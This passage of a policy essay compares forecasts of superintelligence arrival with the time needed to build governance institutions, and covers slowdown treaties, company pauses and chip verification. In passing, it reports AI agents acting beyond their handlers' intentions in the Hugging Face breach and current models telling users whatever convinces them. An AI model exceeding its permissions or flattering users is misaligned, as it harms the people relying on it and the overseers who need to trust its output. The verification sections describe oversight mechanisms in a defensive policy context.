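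Ord has other reasons to expect a longer wait. Companies cannot keep multiplying their computing power at the recent rate, because chip factories take years to build. The biggest recent gains also came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, which is possible in few other kinds of work. Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo on a narrower question, whether better AI could produce many years of progress from a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is still limited.

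A rule is useful only while someone can still enforce it, and that period may end before superintelligence arrives, so none of these dates is quite *T*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI will become harder to monitor as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. So an inspectorate that opens in 2035 might be too late even if Ord's median is right.

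These forecasts are so far apart that planning around any one of them is risky. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes nothing decisive can happen in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer.

### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have much longer than most of these forecasts imply. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, which is slow. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, with the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous, because regulation and liability hold companies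 back. They think governments can mostly adapt as the effects appear.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. A reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that today's models cannot automate office work in general, because they lack the basic ability to learn on the job. Ord makes a similar point about superintelligence, comparing it to a brilliant new graduate who has never worked. He guesses that it might need from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to match an experienced senior professional.

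But AI is spreading quickly inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin. According to Patel's November essay, OpenAI's heaviest-using researchers went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent testing organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

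Harm can also come before wide adoption. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials when only a few organisations could use it. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* lists the breach of Hugging Face among incidents in which AI agents did things their handlers had not intended.

So *T* probably differs from one problem to another. For hiring software or medical devices, which the EU regulates as high-risk, the slow-spread view is persuasive, and a rule that arrives in 2028 can still achieve most of its purpose. That view is much less reassuring about how AI developers use their own models, because they can adopt a new model the day they finish training it.

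### The critical path in numbers

The total time depends heavily on whether the stages overlap. Suppose, as an invented example, that understanding the risk takes four years, policy three, design two and creation five. If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, they take 14 years.

Now suppose that policy and design both begin after the first year, while researchers are still studying the risk. Design ends in year three, and understanding and policy end in year four. Creation takes five more years, for a total of nine. If governments cut creation to two years by giving the job to an existing body, the total falls to six.

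This section compares these totals with the forecasts by assuming that the technology, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year. If its median arrival is *m* years away, the chance that a process lasting *D* years finishes first is 2 to the power −*D*/*m*. A median of 12 years matches Ord's date. A median of four years gives the technology a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, which favors governments because Patel expects it by then.

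| How the work is organised | Total years | Chance of finishing first, median 12 years | Chance of finishing first, median 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after another | 14 | 45% | 9% |
| Policy and design start after year one | 9 | 59% | 21% |
| The same, using an existing body | 6 | 71% | 35% |

Reorganising the work raises the chance of finishing in time under both forecasts. The proportional gain is larger under the shorter forecast, where the chance quadruples. Even so, under that forecast the fastest process is more likely than not to finish too late.

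The constant yearly chance is a simplification, and people who expect AI to speed up its own development would say the chance rises over time. It also doesn't match Ord's range, which allows for a much longer wait, but a lopsided curve fitted to Ord's median and range gives 46%, 60% and 74%, almost the same as the middle column.

The invented stage lengths and the starting point matter much more. Governments already have something to build on in December 2026, since researchers have described many of the risks and the EU and California have working laws. A 14-year process that is already five years along has the same chance of finishing first as a new nine-year one. The example also counts a finished process as a success even if the body it creates has no real power.

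### Plans to gain time

Governments can also try to make *T* longer. In *A Narrow Path*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors propose that countries first pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone building superintelligence for 20 years. Under the plan, countries would then build an international system stable enough to survive rivalry between them before developing transformative AI under human control.

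In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti gives three reasons for the 20-year figure. First, choosing a number forces planners to check whether their measures would hold for that long. Second, governments are slow, and so is the science needed to understand intelligence. Third, big projects tend to overrun. Miotti says that people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to think 20 years may be too few. The figure is in line with past cases, though he does not derive it from them. Nuclear inspections began 23 years after the discovery of fission, and limits on ozone-depleting chemicals began 15 years after the first warning.

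Scher and his colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, would halt progress towards it for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades. They have written the full text of a treaty under which:

- the United States and China lead a coalition and are the first members of its governing council
- nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk
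- training above 10²² calculations needs approval and monitoring
- the coalition restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.

They also describe a staged version that starts from today's conditions and builds up to the full agreement. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

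In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for a shorter delay, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI development continues under a shared limit on capability, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems roughly match the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

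Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives two reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) for limiting the slowdown to about a decade. The first is that agreements break down: the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years. The second is that chips and training methods keep improving, so a university-sized computer might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and nobody could then detect all the cheating. A slowdown can therefore fail if it lasts too long, as well as if it ends too soon.

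Delaying superintelligence would still leave most institutions little time to adapt. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, says that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s even with the delay. Tax and welfare systems would have to adjust to that within about ten years.

### What AI companies have offered

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), the employees' statement, asks for less than these plans do, since it requests the tools for a slowdown but not a slowdown itself. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Fortune reported, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They cite competition as the reason, since no company or country wants to slow down alone.

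Their employers went further in September, when the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The first measurable delay came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, and that smaller research projects continued. Amodei called for a federal law, because only a law would bind every company. A few hours later, OpenAI replied by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

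In the example above, with a median of four years and a nine-year process, delaying the whole industry by six weeks would add less than half a percentage point to the chance that the process finishes first. A one-year delay would raise that chance from 21% to 25%.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research, with a cap of 15% from January 2027. They think this could gain a year, but expect that would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

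The companies' statements are also in tension with their other aims. Anthropic has published a paper that forecasts transformative AI by 2028 and describes how the United States could stay ahead of China. A company can sincerely want a slower industry and still try to lead it, but Chinese officials may suspect that an American slowdown plan is meant to keep China behind. Patel's summary of the November debate suggests that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

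### Keeping track of the chips

Most plans to slow AI development depend on someone being able to check how AI companies use their chips. This looks feasible because few companies can make advanced chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It also warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

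The AI Futures Project's plan would work roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China agree that chip factories will sell only to licensed buyers, and each sends auditors to check.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres by their size and electricity use.
3. They move the chips into registered data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. Devices in those centres show what the chips are doing without giving away the models.

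In the fourth step, inspectors must distinguish training, which makes a new model, from inference, which runs an existing one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a company had used, or which training techniques, without revealing the model's weights. The chips could also record how they are connected, which would help inspectors identify training, because training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very fast. Until such chips exist, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in the data centres. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

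The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The second estimate holds only if training methods don't improve much. One reader of the group's announcement objected that researchers might publish a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. Another replied that the plan includes serious efforts to slow such research. Both can be right, because inspectors have no way to track ideas that compares to counting chips.

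Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Past arms control suggests that arguments about how to use it could add to that time. At Votkinsk, for example, the X-ray scanner was not running until 27 months after the two governments signed the treaty.

Some methods could be cruder and quicker. Under the proposal in Nautilus, factories would stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that can run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Inspectors would then have less to check at each new data centre, although the training chips already in use would remain a problem. Ord thinks many people dismiss AI verification after less than a day's thought. He recalls that the United States cut surplus bombers apart and left the pieces in the open, where its rival could see them from above, and he thinks governments could similarly destroy matching numbers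 of chips.

### Work that can start early

A treaty text is one of the easiest things to prepare. Scher and colleagues want theirs ready for the day leaders become willing to negotiate, and Alexander makes the same case for the AI Futures Project's plan. This fits the finding that crises speed up work already under way. But in the nine-year version of the example, design already ends a year before creation can begin, so having a finished draft on day one would save no time. Likewise, the Americans designed the Baruch Plan quickly, but that did nothing to resolve Soviet objections.

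Preparing verification may save more time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to research, safety and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. This can start before governments agree on a limit. Once auditors can check the reports, governments can add a cap with some hope of enforcing it. Without verification, a company could obey a rule at its known data centres and break it elsewhere. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability.

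Both ideas would create part of the institution before governments have settled the policy. Such work can end up waiting for a treaty, as the monitoring network for nuclear tests has. But audited reports would be useful even without a treaty, because governments could learn from them how fast companies were automating research.

In the example, creating a new body is the longest stage, so widening the mandate of an existing one saves the most time. Britain's testing institute already has staff who can examine models, and Parliament could give it the power to demand access. The WHO's amended health regulations took effect while the pandemic treaty still lacked its annex. But old powers may fit new problems badly, as with the export law that the Commerce Department used against Mythos.

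AI can already help officials compare drafts and search for loopholes, and the AI Futures Project hopes that reliable AI forecasters will one day help voters and politicians see where a policy leads. In the example, however, if AI halves the time for understanding and design while politics takes as long as before, policy still ends in year four and the total is still nine years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up technology far more than institutions. AI advice cannot remove a veto, and a senator who opposes a treaty for the sake of an industry at home may use that advice to oppose it more effectively.

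Officials would also need a reason to trust the advice. Ord complains that current models tend to give whatever answer the user will find convincing, and he would prefer them to point out the weakest parts of their own arguments. The advice would be even harder to trust if it were about regulating the company that built the model.

Slow projects can still be worth starting when time may be short. Ord estimates that the risk of AI arriving first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, which matters little if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one. The constant-rate model gives similar losses of 25% if the median arrival time is 12 years and 58% if it is four.

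### A slowdown needs institutions too

The most obvious objection to slowing AI to gain time is that a slowdown would have to go through the same four stages. If governments could complete those stages in two years, the objection goes, they would hardly need the extra time.

This is only partly right, because a slowdown can be simpler than the institutions it allows time to build. The next example uses the nine-year process again, with a median of four years, and adds a slowdown that holds perfectly for ten years once it begins.

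| Slowdown | Chance that the nine-year process finishes first |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Takes six years to set up | 35% |
| Takes two years to set up | 71% |

Even the slower version helps, because it begins before the nine-year process would have ended. The deciding factor is the chance that the technology arrives before the slowdown. This favours a rough limit that governments can apply soon over a better one that needs long negotiation.

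Starting without China could save time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States begin with its own rules and then seek an international agreement. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power. These estimates make the six months in Scher and colleagues' paper look too pessimistic, though they depend on American export controls continuing to work. Denying China chips to keep that lead may also make a later agreement harder.

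Even without a treaty, the United States would need Congress to pass a law to slow AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections, and an AI bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump opposes slowing AI and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, so ignorance of the risk is not the main obstacle. According to the article, Congress could still pass narrower measures that both parties support, such as stopping China from stealing model weights, or attach AI rules to bills that must pass.

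### Rules that come too soon

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The subtitle of the November debate quotes the worry that after a pause now, people "still won't understand what's at stake." Ord also expects an agreement to become easier as leaders see for themselves what AI can do. Waiting for more evidence is sensible if progress is gradual. But in an intelligence explosion, the convincing evidence might appear only months before the deadline, too late for even the six-year process. The employees' statement proposes building now the means to slow down, and deciding later whether to use them. This is a reasonable answer to both worries, provided the decision can be made quickly.

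An early rule can also make a mistake hard to undo. The EU had to redesign its AI Act around general-purpose models before passing it. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and as methods improve, new models trained at their limit would be more capable every year. They would let the coalition change its thresholds with the agreement of only a few governments. That makes mistakes easier to correct, as Collingridge advised, but it leaves much of the power with Washington and Beijing.

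Narayanan and Kapoor see this concentration of power as a danger in itself. They argue that restricting advanced AI to a few approved organisations would leave society more exposed if one failed or abused its position. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the current race creates more. Miotti responds that governments already ban people from building nuclear weapons, and that few would call this tyranny.

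Nuclear weapons are a weaker comparison for AI because hardly anyone has a peaceful use for a bomb, while millions of people and companies use AI chips for ordinary work. The effect of restrictions on these users depends heavily on how narrow the rules are and who can challenge them. A cap on the few largest training runs would affect a handful of companies, but controls on research papers and small clusters of chips would reach universities. The secret approval system in Washington shows how quickly a government can take such powers without saying how it will use them. Drafting public thresholds and a right of appeal would take some time, but much of that work could be done before the auditors and their equipment are ready.
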